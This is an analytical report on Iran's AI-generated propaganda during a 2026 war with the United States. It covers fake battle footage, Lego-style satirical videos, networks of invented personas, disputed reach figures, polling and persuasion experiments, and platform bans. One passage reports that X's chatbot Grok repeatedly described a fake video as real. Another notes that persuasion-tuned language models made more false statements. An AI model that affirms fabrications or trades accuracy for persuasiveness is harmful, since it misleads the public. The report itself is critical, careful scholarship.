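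In a TIME essay, Renée DiResta, who studies online propaganda at Georgetown University, argued that AI propaganda often aims simply to go viral. People share it because it is funny, shocking or familiar, and may not believe it, according to the summary in Boston Global Forum's *When Virality Is The Message* (2026). The newsletter essay *Stop Calling It Disinformation* goes further, arguing that the Lego-style videos work through repetition, which makes a picture of the war feel coherent before anyone has judged a single claim. One reader objected that Tehran's AI fakes of American losses are still disinformation, and that calling everything propaganda makes it harder to trace who intended what.

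The objection is a good one, and DiResta's other work supports it. She and Josh Goldstein found that well-resourced states now combine open and covert propaganda, building broadcasters, diplomatic accounts and networks of fake people and using them together. The McCourt School's *Full-Spectrum Propaganda, Explained* summarizes this research. Brandt's diagnosis is right about many individual jokes and videos, but it doesn't describe everything that Iran and its supporters put online during the war, and she doesn't claim that it does.

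### Fabricated battle footage

Stuart Thompson and Alexander Cardia of The New York Times identified more than 110 AI-generated images and videos from the first two weeks of the war. Their article of 13 March, excerpted in Art of the Prank's *You Say You Want a Revolution*, lists scenes of Israelis cowering from explosions in Tel Aviv, Iranians mourning their dead and American warships under attack. The number includes only the distinct fakes that the reporters found, not every copy, and the real total must be higher.

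The fakes often looked more dramatic than real footage. People generally film real strikes from far away and at night, whereas the AI versions had mushroom clouds and glowing missiles, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*. But "people believe it and they're amplifying it," the digital forensics expert Hany Farid said in a CNN report carried by ABC 17 News. By 4 March, Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify thought the war might already have set a record for viral AI fakes, EBU Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines* reported.

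Some of this material came from the Iranian state. The state-controlled Tehran Times published a satellite image of a destroyed American radar in Qatar that turned out to be an AI-altered Google Earth picture. The Revolutionary Guards claimed to have attacked the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln, and AI images of the ship in flames followed. The United States said the attack had failed and the ship was undamaged. The German magazine Der Spiegel also removed several pictures from its reports on Iran because AI had very probably made them. They had come from an agency called SalamPix through a French photo agency, and an Iranian photographer admitted feeding pictures from a Revolutionary Guards platform into that supply chain without labeling them.

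Pro-Iran fakes do not always come from Iran. Tuquero found that many of the accounts spreading false material had no known link to the Iranian government. Max Lesser of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies told her he had seen false claims from accounts in India and Pakistan, some of which appeared to be earning money. X pays users according to how many people see their posts, as Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* points out, so posting about an invented missile strike can earn money. Someone who knowingly posts a fake for money is still spreading disinformation, but not on behalf of a state.

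The intent behind a video can also change as people repost it. Malashenko (2026), in *Video Does NOT Show Real Bombing Of Tel Aviv In March 2026*, traced one fake to posts whose descriptions ended by saying the video was AI-generated and for entertainment only. Yet the camera shakes slightly as the supposed filmer adjusts the zoom, which makes the scene more convincing. The original poster could claim to have been honest, but anyone who reposted the clip without the description made it look like evidence of a real attack.

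Another man kept a fake video online after it was exposed, in a post that had drawn four million views. According to The Forward, he wrote that the video might not be real "but the devastation it evokes is real", meaning the destruction of Gaza. He had disclosed that the footage was false, so he was no longer trying to deceive anyone about it, but the clip could still mislead people who saw it without his explanation. Replies from X's chatbot Grok had repeatedly described the video as real.

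### Cyabra's figures

Cyabra, which sells social media monitoring and has a commercial interest in the threat looking big, also tried to measure the deceptive content. Cyabra's *The AI Propaganda War* (2026) counts more than 37,000 pieces of content on X, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok from 28 February to 7 March, with over 145 million views and 9.4 million reactions and other engagements. TikTok accounted for 72 percent of the views.

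Press reports somewhat overstated these findings. Myers and colleagues wrote that fake accounts had earned the 145 million views in two weeks. Cyabra studied a period of about one week, and its report attributes only 18 million "potential views" to fake accounts. If the two measures are comparable, fake accounts produced about an eighth of the total. The report also describes the 37,000 items inconsistently. Its summary calls them "AI-generated or manipulated", but a later page describes them as content promoting Iran's narrative, which could include sincere posts and real footage.

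Cyabra concluded that the campaign was coordinated and came from Iran. It cited identical videos and captions, shared hashtags and bursts of activity, such as 1,053 posts at 7 a.m. UTC on 5 March. Coordination would produce those patterns, but so might thousands of people copying a viral clip. The evidence that the campaign came from Iran is mainly that its messages and one hashtag resemble those of earlier campaigns Cyabra had linked to Iran.

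Cyabra's report is more persuasive about individual accounts. One TikTok user claimed to live in Los Angeles, but Cyabra placed the account in Iran, without explaining how it determined the location. The account had been dormant for months before the war, then drew 3.3 million views with videos of fabricated attacks. Several captions seemed to include the instructions the user had typed into the video generator.

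### Invented people in Texas and Scotland

*From Texas to Tehran* (Murray and Linvill, 2026) examines a network of accounts that deceived people about who was posting. Murray and Linvill attribute the network to the Revolutionary Guards and, in their abstract, count at least 62 accounts. The Jerusalem Post's breakdown adds up to 61, with 47 on X, nine on Instagram and five on Bluesky.

Thirteen of the X accounts posed as Latinas in Texas, California, Venezuela and Chile who cared about social justice. The rest of the network claimed to be in England, Scotland and Ireland, mostly as women with names like Lucy or Fiona. Their profile pictures were stolen or AI-generated. Before the war, the "Latinas" attacked Trump and his immigration policy, while the "Scots" campaigned for independence and posted pretty landscapes, which Euronews (2026) describes as a way to build a following. Most of the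 accounts were less than a year old, though some dated from December 2023, according to Fox News' *Iranian regime spreading anti-Israel propaganda across dozens of social media accounts*.

Platform data linked many of the accounts to Iran. X showed that five had connected through an "Iran Android App" and ten through a "West Asia Android App", and Instagram placed eight of its nine accounts in Iran. VPNs can distort such data, as ISD's *How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda* warns about a different set of accounts, which posed as news outlets. But someone pretending to live in Glasgow has little reason to fake a connection to Iran. The data alone would not tie the accounts to the Revolutionary Guards, and the study also connects them to earlier Iranian campaigns about Scottish independence.

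The network started posting about the war within 24 hours of the first strikes. Accounts that had discussed Scottish politics for months now praised Ali Khamenei as a martyr, and at least one posted an AI image of a wrecked American base. Murray and Linvill think Iran was using every resource it had to shorten the war, even accounts poorly suited to reaching Americans or Israelis. Any genuine followers who had come for Scottish independence must have found the change odd.

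The X accounts produced 59,403 original posts, but their reach was relatively limited, according to the study. AI played a small part, and the researchers saw no sign that a language model had written the text, which contained occasional human errors. Myers and colleagues reported that some posts were copied word for word from Western influencers. X suspended most of the accounts after the study came out.

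These accounts were almost the opposite of a Lego-style video. Much of what they posted was opinion that real people in Scotland or Texas hold, and it needed no fake footage, but the people posting it did not exist. Brooking similarly told Tuquero that Iran's covert propaganda is biased but "rarely wholly invented". It is deceptive even when every sentence is true, because readers think they are hearing from a neighbor.

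### Suspected accounts on Bluesky

CSIS's *Tapping into America’s Distaste for Forever Wars* examined 19 accounts on Bluesky, a social network whose largest group of users is American. Researchers at the Washington think tank picked accounts that behaved like known Iranian ones. Signs included bot-like posting, links to Iranian websites that the US Justice Department had flagged and sudden changes of subject. The researchers collected 9,012 posts from 28 February to 31 March. About 58 percent were the accounts' own posts, and the rest were reposts. They sorted the posts by theme with help from software, including Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.6.

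Posts that played on divisions over the war made up 23 percent of the total and did best, averaging 150 reposts and 470 likes. Their subjects included the Epstein files, gas prices and cuts to food aid. Posts that blamed Israel for the war averaged 54 reposts, and posts about Iran's strength or suffering averaged 45. In a statistical model, the divisive posts got about 41 percent more reposts than the baseline, while posts about Iran itself got about 35 percent fewer. Negative posts spread further, but abusive ones did worse.

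The result fits the idea that Iran gains more from American quarrels than from praising itself. But the averages mix the suspected accounts' own posts with posts they shared from other people. If the divisive posts came more often from popular American critics of Trump, and the model didn't account for who wrote each post, the 41 percent could partly reflect those critics' large followings.

It is also uncertain whether the 19 accounts were Iranian. CSIS states that its findings are not proof of an Iranian operation, although it refers elsewhere to "Iran's disinformation machine". The researchers chose accounts partly for being anti-Israel, pro-Palestinian and hostile to Trump, so those themes were to be expected in the posts. Some of the content was false or baseless, such as a rumor that Trump's son Barron had bought oil futures just before the war. However, a complaint about the price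 of gas is not disinformation, and an American who opposed the war and posted all day could have looked much like the accounts CSIS was searching for.

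## How many people saw it and whether it changed minds

Claims that Iran's content worked usually rest on big audience figures. In the spring of 2026, several organizations measured reach (how many times people saw something) and engagement (how often they reacted to it), each for different material. No one appears to have published a measurement of persuasion, meaning whether the Iranian videos changed what people think.

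### Official accounts on X

Sikora and Bodnar studied about 150 X accounts belonging to Iranian embassies, diplomats and government figures, comparing the 50 days before the war with its first 50 days, which ended on 18 April. They left out Ali Khamenei's accounts because he died on the first day of the war. The totals in this table are theirs, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

| Measure | 50 days before | First 50 days of war | Change in total | Change per post |
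|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 10,500 | 40,000 | 3.8 times | – |
| Views | 55 million | 896 million | 16 times | 4.3 times |
| Likes | 660,000 | 22 million | 33 times | 8.7 times |
| Comments | 191,000 | 870,000 | 4.6 times | 1.2 times |
| Shares | 4.3 million | 76 million | 18 times | 4.6 times |

The study's best-known figure, a thirtyfold rise, applies only to likes. Views rose about sixteenfold; the study's figure of fourteenfold appears to be an arithmetic error. Some of the growth came from the accounts posting almost four times as much as before. The average post got about four times as many views and nine times as many likes.

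The accounts got one like for every 83 views before the war and one for every 41 during it. A war makes people curious about what the enemy's embassies are posting, but it doesn't obviously make them like the posts, so the jokes probably explain some of the increase. Comments per post rose by only about a fifth, which suggests that most of the new audience liked posts without commenting.

The share totals look wrong. People on X usually like posts far more often than they share them, and the study's top posts fit that pattern, with 216,000 likes for the most-liked and 46,000 shares for the most-shared. But in the totals there are more than three shares for every like, and the figures would mean that one view in twelve led to a share.

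Reposts may explain this. X's data feed has traditionally attached the original post's share count, but not its likes, to every repost. If ten embassies repost a message from the foreign minister that has 5,000 shares, a monitoring tool can add 50,000 shares to the total. ASL19, a group that helps Iranians get around internet censorship, found in *Inside the Influence Network of Iran’s Diplomatic Missions on X* (2026) that 44 percent of the embassies' posts were reposts. At that rate, about 17,600 of the 40,000 posts would be reposts, and 76 million shares would average roughly 4,300 per repost, which is believable for messages from senior officials. Sikora and Bodnar don't define "shares", so this remains a guess, but the total is not a reliable count of people sharing Iranian jokes with their friends.

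ASL19 covered 98 embassy and consulate accounts from 28 February to 10 May. It counted more than 42,600 posts, 597 million views and 23.2 million engagements, which include clicks as well as likes and comments. Engagement was 80 times higher than in the 72 days before the war. That implies the 98 accounts together had only about 290,000 engagements in the earlier period, and this low starting figure partly explains the large increase.

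ASL19 counted about 300 million fewer views than Sikora and Bodnar over a period 22 days longer, probably because its list leaves out politicians such as the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, and the parliament speaker, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf. Each of them got more likes in the first 50 days of the war than all 150 accounts had received in the 50 days before it. If the two groups' tools count views the same way, at least a third of Sikora and Bodnar's 896 million views went to accounts outside ASL19's list. A wartime foreign minister posts many ordinary statements, so that total doesn't measure how many people watched memes.

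Two hundred posts passed a million views, compared with two before the war. The video of Jesus hitting Trump had 24.1 million views, the "Blockade" song 8.8 million and "We've lost the keys" 6.9 million. Together, those three made up less than five percent of total views. The account of Iran's embassy in South Africa went from roughly 4,000 followers to more than 150,000, and that of its embassy in Zimbabwe gained 71,000 in a week.

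Sikora and Bodnar argue that the war alone cannot explain these gains. The higher rate of likes supports their argument, but they had no comparison group, such as Israel's embassies in the same weeks or Ukraine's in 2022. ASL19 found that engagement peaked in early April, when Trump was threatening Iran's power plants and bridges. The embassies posted some of their best jokes in those days, but the news was also at its most frightening, so the peak could be due to the jokes, the war or both.

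### Explosive Media's audience

The main estimate of the audience for the Lego-style videos comes from RRM Canada, which also linked their maker to the Iranian state. It wrote that "at least 83 million users" around the world watched them in March 2026, mostly on TikTok. Elsewhere in the same report, including in its graphs, RRM Canada calls the 83 million "total views". The figure almost certainly means 83 million views from a smaller number of people, since one person can add several views by rewatching a video.

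RRM Canada also estimated that 200 million users had "likely" seen at least one of the videos. The only reason it gives for going above 83 million is that platforms often removed the videos, which would make the count incomplete. It doesn't explain how it reached the larger number, so readers can't check it. Common Dreams' *Iran Says YouTube Is Trying to 'Suppress the Truth'*, written in April after YouTube closed the group's channel, mentions only "tens of millions of views".

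RRM Canada's example of a widely viewed video is the GB News post on TikTok, which labeled the clip as propaganda. If RRM Canada's total of 83 million views includes posts like that, some of those views came from people watching news coverage.

RRM Canada divided the views by location into Iran, Russia and "other". Iran and Russia accounted for only 4.38 percent, but "other" combines the United States with every other country. Even if every view had come from a different American adult, more than two thirds of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States would not have watched. If a quarter of the views were American and each viewer watched three times, the audience would be about seven million people, or under three percent of adults. Those assumptions are only illustrative, and the graphs leave out X and television.

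### The billion views

The largest figure in circulation, over a billion views in the first month of the war, comes from two networks on X that mostly posed as news outlets or commentators on the war, and it has little to do with Lego-style videos. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) counted 772 million views for 23 accounts in one network and 370 million for 18 in the other between 28 February and 27 March. RRM Canada, citing ISD, describes the figure more broadly, as an estimate of views for Iran's "broader AI-driven operations", including cartoons in the style of Minecraft and Pixar.

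ISD called the larger network BRICS4CLICKS. Its accounts were named like news services from Iran, Russia, China, India or North Korea, though X's data placed all of them in West Asia. Its most-viewed post listed the countries whose ships could pass through the Strait of Hormuz. It also spread AI footage of captured American soldiers and of an attack on Tel Aviv. Posts mentioning Epstein, the main theme of the satirical videos, drew 17.7 million views, or about two percent of the network's total.

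The biggest post from the smaller network, Verified4War, spread a false rumor that Netanyahu was dead. Posts spreading that rumor drew more than 43 million views. The network also shared some Lego-style clips that had already gone viral through Iranian state media, but ISD does not report their views separately. One account, "Times of Iran News", accounted for about 40 percent of the network's views and had changed its name 69 times since 2021.

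In each network, more than 80 percent of the reposts were accounts sharing one another's posts. Most of the accounts had bought X's blue check, and ISD repeatedly found their posts in X's algorithmic "For You" feed. Iranian embassies shared material from BRICS4CLICKS, but ISD found no other sign of state backing for either network. It couldn't tell whether the people running them wanted money or influence.

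Adding this billion to the figures for embassies and Explosive Media would therefore mix official statements, satire and fake war footage, and might count some posts twice. The audience's location would also still be unknown. Over 55 percent of the embassy posts ASL19 studied were in English, but some of the most popular accounts were in South Africa, Zimbabwe and India, where English is widely used.

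Iran would not win the meme war on reach alone. White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt said the administration's own war clips had generated more than two billion impressions, according to *What to learn from Iran’s outperformance in its meme war* (2026), an article in The Strategist, which is published by an Australian defense think tank. The article dismisses the American campaign as volume without a purpose and ranks Iran's above it. That ranking may be fair, but if so, view counts can't be the proof that Iran succeeded.

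No pollster seems to have published a survey asking Americans whether they had seen Explosive Media's videos and whether they approved of them. YouGov asked both questions about an AI video Trump once posted, which showed him dropping sewage on protesters from a fighter jet. *Most Americans react negatively when shown three AI-generated videos* reported that 36 percent of Americans said they had already seen it. YouGov then showed it to everyone in the survey, and 70 percent disapproved.

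### American opinion before and during the war

More Americans opposed attacking Iran than favored it before the war began and Iran started joking about it. The University of Maryland Critical Issues Poll's *Do Americans Favor Attacking Iran Under the Current Circumstances?* found that 21 percent favored starting an attack in early February, 49 percent opposed it and 30 percent didn't know. According to FOX 13's *Attack on Iran would have low support in US, poll finds*, only 40 percent of Republicans and 6 percent of Democrats were in favor. Two weeks later, YouGov's *Few Americans support U.S. military action against Iran* (2026) found that 27 percent supported using military force and 49 percent again opposed it.

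When the bombing began, many Republicans who had been unsure about the war or opposed to it began to support it. Brookings' *Most Americans say the Iran war is bad for America* (2026) cites an early wartime poll in which 77 percent of Republicans supported the war. Democrats and independents did not shift in the same way, so the country never had the surge of unity that often comes at the start of a war.

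*War with No Rally-Round-the-Flag* (Ramsay and Gallagher, 2026) reviewed the American polls from 28 February to 30 April and found that majority attitudes formed almost immediately. In a CNN poll that ended on 1 March, 60 percent disapproved of the decision to take military action, and 60 percent said Trump had no clear plan for Iran. Explosive Media posted its first English Lego-style video six days after the poll ended. The videos therefore can't have created the majority, but they could have strengthened it or stopped it from shrinking.

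Support for the war did slip afterwards. An early Fox News poll found an even split, the best early result for the White House, while other polls in the first days found support between 41 and 44 percent. YouGov measured 35 percent on 17 March and 31 percent by 20 April, but in between it changed the wording of its question from "attacks on Iran" to "the war with Iran", and "war" tends to lower support. In the second half of March, 38 percent told Pew that using force had been the right decision and 59 percent said it had been wrong. By late April, 61 percent in an ABC/Washington Post poll called it a mistake.

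Public opinion hardly changed after that. In May, YouGov's *Few Americans approve of Trump's handling of Iran* found that 60 percent were against the war and 30 percent were for it. In July, after the ceasefire had collapsed, AP-NORC's *Most say the war with Iran is not worth fighting* (2026) found that 33 percent thought the war had been worth fighting and 64 percent did not.

Democrats and Republicans were sharply divided over the war throughout. Shepard and Daniller (2026) found in *Americans Broadly Disapprove of U.S. Military Action in Iran* that 88 percent of Democrats and people leaning Democratic thought the decision to strike was wrong, while 71 percent of Republicans and people leaning Republican thought it was right. In July, 61 percent of Republicans and 10 percent of Democrats thought the war had been worth it.

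Age mattered mainly among Republicans. Shepard and Daniller found that 84 percent of Republicans aged 65 and over approved of how Trump was handling the conflict, compared with 49 percent of those under 30. Younger people spend more time on the platforms where the videos spread, so the gap could mean that the videos were winning over young conservatives, but it could also mean that young conservatives had believed Trump's promise to stay out of wars. Age made little difference among Democrats, but 90 percent of them disapproved, which left few to persuade. In the Maryland poll from May that Brookings describes, 55 percent of adults under 35 and 57 percent of older adults said the war had done American interests more harm than good.

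### Why the polls can't isolate the videos

Americans had plenty of other reasons to turn against the war. *Gas Prices Are Americans’ Top Concern in Iran War* (Poushter, Schulman and Prozorovsky, 2026) found that 69 percent were very or extremely concerned about higher fuel prices, more than about any other outcome in the survey. Among Republicans, 56 percent of those who shared that concern were confident in Trump on Iran, compared with 86 percent of those who weren't concerned about prices. In early May, 86 percent of Americans surveyed said the war was bad for the cost of living, according to *Americans Say the Iran War Is Bad for the United States* (Chicago Council on Global Affairs, 2026).

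Ramsay and Gallagher think commentators overemphasize gas prices. Majorities also objected that Trump hadn't asked Congress, that Iran had posed no imminent threat and that the administration hadn't explained its reasons. But these too are ordinary American arguments that people could arrive at without Iranian propaganda.

These polls can't isolate the videos' effect on opinion, because the war, the prices and the videos all came during the same weeks and none of the polls asked who had watched the videos. Even asking would not have been enough, because people who already despised Trump were more likely to seek out a song mocking him, or to have friends who sent it. Viewers would therefore have been more antiwar than nonviewers even if the videos changed nobody's mind.

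A real effect could also be too small for polls to detect. If one American in five saw the videos, and they turned one viewer in twenty against the war, national opposition would rise by one percentage point. Pew's surveys of about 3,500 people each have a margin of error of nearly two points, and the margin for a change between two surveys is larger. The polls make a dramatic effect unlikely, but they can't rule out a small one, and even one point could matter a lot in a close election.

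### Whether Americans accepted Iran's claims

Polls about the videos' specific claims are better evidence of whether they changed minds than polls on overall support for the war. *Stunning poll reveals what Americans think of Trump's Iran war* (2026), an article in the left-leaning outlet Raw Story, reported on a survey by the progressive firm Data for Progress. By the middle of March, the survey found, a majority of Americans believed that Trump had attacked Iran at least partly to distract from the Epstein scandal. The first Lego-style film had made the same claim about a week earlier. But Trump's American critics had been making it too, and some were calling the war "Operation Epstein Fury", a pun on its official name, Operation Epic Fury. Without a similar poll from the first days of the war, nobody can tell whether the videos persuaded anyone.

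Opinion in these polls shifted most on Israel. Napolitan News Service's *Iran War Shakes Up Views of Allies and Enemies* (2026), a survey of 1,000 registered voters in May, found that 33 percent called Israel an ally, down 25 points from early March. Even among Republicans, the share fell 21 points. In the ABC/Washington Post poll, 52 percent thought Israel had too much influence on Trump's decision to strike. Another late-April survey, by the Institute for Global Affairs (2026), found that 45 percent believed the relationship with Israel hurt American interests more than it helped them.

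The "Israel First" videos would have produced this change if they had worked, and it came while they were spreading. But the war itself is a simpler cause, since the United States was fighting beside Israel in a conflict most Americans disliked. Tucker Carlson and other prominent conservatives were also making the argument to far larger loyal audiences. And in a poll on 6–8 March, when the English-language videos had barely begun, a majority already thought that the war benefited Israel more than the United States. The Institute for Middle East Understanding, a pro-Palestinian group, sponsored the poll.

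Few Americans accepted the claim that Iran had won. Explosive Media announced victory when the ceasefire began, but only 17 percent of Americans told YouGov on 8 April that Iran was winning, and 16 percent said so in May. The University of Maryland Critical Issues Poll, which let people answer that it was too early to tell, found 7 percent in May. Its *Poll on Iran War July 2026* (2026) found 13 percent in mid-July, with 22 percent of Democrats and 3 percent of Republicans holding that view. Its *Tracking Opinion on Iran War* showed 11 percent a week later.

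In the May poll, 38 percent of Americans thought neither country had won or was winning, and fewer than one in six chose the United States. Americans can believe that their president has failed without believing that Iran has won, and the videos may have contributed more to the first belief than the second.

### Iran's image

In the first days of the war, YouGov (2026) found that 4 percent of Americans had a favorable opinion of Iran's government and 75 percent had an unfavorable one. But 53 percent had a favorable opinion of the Iranian people, so a funny video that seemed to come from ordinary young Iranians could benefit from some existing goodwill.

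Early in March, 48 percent of registered voters told Quinnipiac that killing Khamenei and more than 40 other Iranian leaders had been justified, and 43 percent said it had not. Later that month, when the videos had been presenting Iran as the avenger of dead children for about three weeks, Poushter and colleagues asked whether Iran was doing enough to avoid civilian casualties. Eleven percent of respondents said it was, and 69 percent said it wasn't. Among Democrats, 65 percent said it wasn't.

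One survey result seems to show American attitudes toward Iran softening, but the videos may not be the cause. In the Napolitan survey, 56 percent of voters called Iran an enemy in May, down 16 points from January, with a 20-point drop among Democrats. The share calling Russia an enemy also fell, by 17 points, though Russia had not been posting Lego-style rap videos about Trump. Perhaps voters had become less willing to call any country an enemy, or something about the survey had changed. Either would explain both declines.

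In January, 36 percent of Americans called Iran an enemy in a YouGov poll that also offered "unfriendly" as an answer. By the first days of the war, the share had risen to 58 percent. Repeating the question in May would have been a good test of whether the jokes reversed any of that rise, but no such result appears to be public.

Polls outside the United States show a similar picture. *A world more afraid* (Aris, 2026) reports that the Democracy Perception Index surveyed 94,146 people in 98 countries between 19 March and 21 April. Iran had the fourth-worst image of any country, according to *Global democracy perception of US collapses, behind Russia and China* (bne IntelliNews, 2026), and the United States had the fifth-worst. Iran was therefore still unpopular, though the ranking doesn't show whether its score had improved a little. The United States' net rating fell from plus 22 percent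 in 2024 to minus 5 in 2025 and minus 16 in 2026, so most of the damage came before the war. *USA Stands isolated in the world on Iran War* (Gallup Pakistan, 2026) summarizes a poll in 17 countries, in most of which the most common view was that both sides were responsible.

### Experiments with propaganda and jokes

Experiments can show how content affects people because researchers randomly assign who sees it. For the 2024 paper *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?*, Josh Goldstein and colleagues took six articles from covert propaganda campaigns linked to Iran or Russia. They had GPT-3, a language model from 2020, write new articles making the same claims, then tested both versions on 8,221 Americans. One claim was that most US drone strikes in the Middle East had hit civilians, not terrorists.

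Among people who hadn't read an article on the topic, 24.4 percent agreed with the propaganda's main claim, compared with 47.4 percent of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5 percent of those who read the GPT-3 version. When people improved the instructions to GPT-3 and threw out its weakest articles, the rest were about as persuasive as the originals or more so. The later experiment with articles from the Russian-backed site DC Weekly had a similar result.

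Both experiments tested text that looked like news, mostly on subjects readers knew little about. It is easier to convince someone of a claim they have never considered than to change their opinion of Donald Trump. The researchers also asked for opinions right after people read the text, when effects are usually largest.

Newer language models can be persuasive on familiar political questions as well. In experiments that Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science* in 2025, almost 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 models. The models were most persuasive when they gave many facts and figures, but the versions tuned to be most persuasive also made more false statements. Conversations were considerably more persuasive than fixed messages. Explosive Media's videos are fixed messages with very few facts, so they lack most of what made those chatbots effective.

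In a 2021 study by Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues, Americans watched political videos or read transcripts of them. Those who watched were more likely to believe the events had really happened, but video changed attitudes only slightly more than text did. An openly artificial cartoon can't benefit much from video's added believability.

In 2007 Robin Nabi and colleagues found that people argue less in their heads with a funny message about a social issue, but also dismiss it as just a joke. They saw some evidence that the dismissal fades, leaving an effect that appears only later. In 2018 Nathan Walter and colleagues pooled decades of experiments and found that humor had a small average effect on persuasion. If Nabi's delayed effect is real, researchers testing the Iranian videos would have to question people again after several weeks.

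Viewers also tend to interpret jokes in ways that fit their own politics. Heather LaMarre and colleagues showed 332 people a clip of the American comedian Stephen Colbert, who was then playing a pompous conservative host. Conservatives and liberals found the clip equally funny, but conservatives were more likely to think that Colbert really meant what his character said. A Trump supporter might therefore laugh at the taco video and take it as a harmless tease, or as proof that the president has unnerved his enemies.

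None of these studies tested state-made Lego-style videos during a war, but together they suggest that the videos could have small effects, probably larger on people without firm opinions. Pew found in March that 28 percent of Americans were following the war not too closely or not at all. RRM Canada cites the Atlantic Council's digital researchers as saying that humor drew in such "politically uninvested people". Those viewers would be the most likely to learn about the war from a cartoon and to soon forget what they learned.

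### Whether Iran "won"

Sikora and Bodnar make the most direct case that Iran improved its image. They write that the engagement "suggests" that official accounts had recast a repressive theocracy as a witty underdog, at least for people online. They call this rebranding arguably Iran's most notable win of the war, and they also think it helped people forget or ignore Iran's human rights abuses. They base this on likes, views and their own reading of the posts, and didn't survey the audience.

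Narges Bajoghli describes younger producers trying to reach people beyond the audience for the old martyrdom films, which gives some reason to expect a change. The audience figures fit this account, since millions of people who would never have watched an Iranian war documentary evidently watched these videos. But reaching new people doesn't necessarily change their minds, and Bajoghli also argues that one of the most popular videos appealed to views its audience already held.

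The NUS Middle East Institute presents the Lego-style clips as an example of how a weaker state "can win the propaganda war", citing the attention they received, praise from Westerners and other movements' copying of the format. The copying is decent evidence that the format is good, but not of sympathy for the Iranian government, since that government's opponents copied it too.

The other view is that the videos entertained people who already agreed with them. An expert quoted by Common Dreams said they spread by "hitting on points of disaffection in the United States". The timing of the polls fits this view well, as does the reaction to Trump's threat that a whole civilization would die, which 75 percent of Americans disliked in the ABC/Washington Post poll. When the Zimbabwe embassy asked to move the deadline to the early afternoon, it was mocking a threat that most Americans already disliked.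 In its study of the two X networks, ISD similarly concluded that their content was there to amuse people, and that the information war felt less like a fight for hearts and minds than like "a battle for online clout". That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Sikora and Bodnar's claim about Iran's rebranding, published a week later.

Propaganda that amuses people who already agree with it may still make them more confident, give them a line to repeat to friends, or make it harder for a president to change the subject. Brandt wrote of soft power abroad and of deeper reluctance among Americans to use military force. That reluctance could deepen without anyone changing sides on the war. Polls that measure only support for the war would miss most of these effects.

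Whether Iran succeeded depends on its aim. It got far more attention than its diplomats ever had, and the change in the rate of likes suggests that people enjoyed the videos. Most Americans already opposed the war before the videos appeared, and the available polls contain almost no sign that the videos made them think well of the Islamic Republic.

### A study that could decide it

A fairly cheap randomized experiment would settle much of the question of whether the videos change minds. Researchers would survey a representative group of Americans about the war, Trump, Israel and Iran's government, then show some of them several of the actual videos. A second group would see Lego-style clips with no politics. A third would read the same claims as plain text, which would separate the effect of the jokes from that of the arguments. Telling half of the viewers that the Iranian government is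 a customer of the videos' maker would test whether the source matters. Everyone would answer the survey again immediately afterward and a month later.

Each group would need about 1,500 people to detect a five-point change in opposition to the war, and about 9,400 to detect a two-point change. These figures use the usual standard of an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect and a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. The formula for the size of each group is n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d², where p is the share who oppose the war, about 0.6, and d is the change to be detected. The researchers would need somewhat fewer people because they would know each person's earlier views.

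An experiment like that measures how the videos affect people who are made to watch them. To estimate their effect on the country, researchers would also need to know who watched them in real life and how often. The best source would be a panel of people who had answered questions before the war and agreed to share their viewing histories from TikTok, Instagram and X. Comparing viewers with nonviewers who had started with the same opinions would remove much of the bias that makes ordinary polls useless here. The experiment can still be done at any time, but people's memories and views of the war have changed since the spring, so surveys taken now can't recover what a panel would have recorded in March.

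## What governments, platforms and the press did in response

In the spring of 2026 nobody knew whether the videos were changing minds, but platforms, governments and editors had to decide how to respond. Most of their rules were written for deception, spam or violence, but the best-known videos were cartoons that nobody could mistake for news footage.

### YouTube's ban

Around 10 April, Explosive Media complained on X that its YouTube channel had "just got taken down again for 'violent content'", as Combs (2026) reported in *Iran-linked AI Lego video account removed by YouTube*. But a YouTube spokesman quoted in AFP's *YouTube suspends pro-Iran channel posting Lego-style clips mocking Trump* (2026) said the company had closed the channel on 27 March under its rules on "spam, deceptive practices and scams". The word "again" suggests that the group lost one channel in March, opened a replacement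 and lost that too, which would explain why most press accounts put the ban in April.

The rules YouTube cited are broad. Its *Spam Policy* prohibits fake engagement, repetitive comments and content made only to send viewers to other sites. The National (2026) reports that the rules also cover misleading thumbnails, financial scams and unauthorized use of other people's material. The rule on unauthorized use is the closest match for a film that copies a toy company's figures, but YouTube never said that was why it removed the channel. In a statement quoted in Middle East Eye's *YouTube removes pro-Iran channel producing anti-Trump videos*, YouTube added only that it doesn't allow practices that "take advantage of the YouTube community".

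Small Wars Journal said it was fair to assume that American officials had quietly encouraged the removal, but offered no evidence. If that encouragement amounted to pressure, it could have been illegal, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech on the government's behalf.

The ban did little to stop the videos from circulating. AFP found that other users kept uploading them to YouTube, and the group still had accounts on X, TikTok, Telegram and UpScrolled, a smaller social network. "We're not stopping," it told its Telegram followers. The ban also let Iran's government complain about free speech. Its foreign ministry spokesman accused YouTube of trying to shield Washington's "false narrative from any competing voice", according to Asia Pacific Report's *Iran trolls Trump with AI-generated LEGO video*. When YouTube confirmed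 the ban to The National on 16 April, Iran's government had been keeping most Iranians off the internet for 48 days.

YouTube's enforcement against the Iranian state's supporters was also uneven. It removed the cartoons, but The Jerusalem Post reported in *Youtube platforming members sanctioned by US for supporting IRGC, TTP says* that the watchdog group TTP had found the platform still hosting people whom the United States had sanctioned for supporting the Revolutionary Guards.

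### X, TikTok and Meta

X's main new measure targeted fake footage. Early in the war, X announced that it would temporarily stop sharing advertising revenue with users who posted AI-made videos of armed conflict without a label. The penalty made sense for people who posted invented missile strikes to earn money, but it was no threat to an embassy or anyone else who posted for influence and didn't need the payments.

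X's enforcement looked inconsistent. Its recommended feed kept showing posts from the two networks that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue studied, even though they spread AI-generated war footage. But the penalty applied to payments, which outsiders can't see, so X may have punished more accounts than it appeared to.

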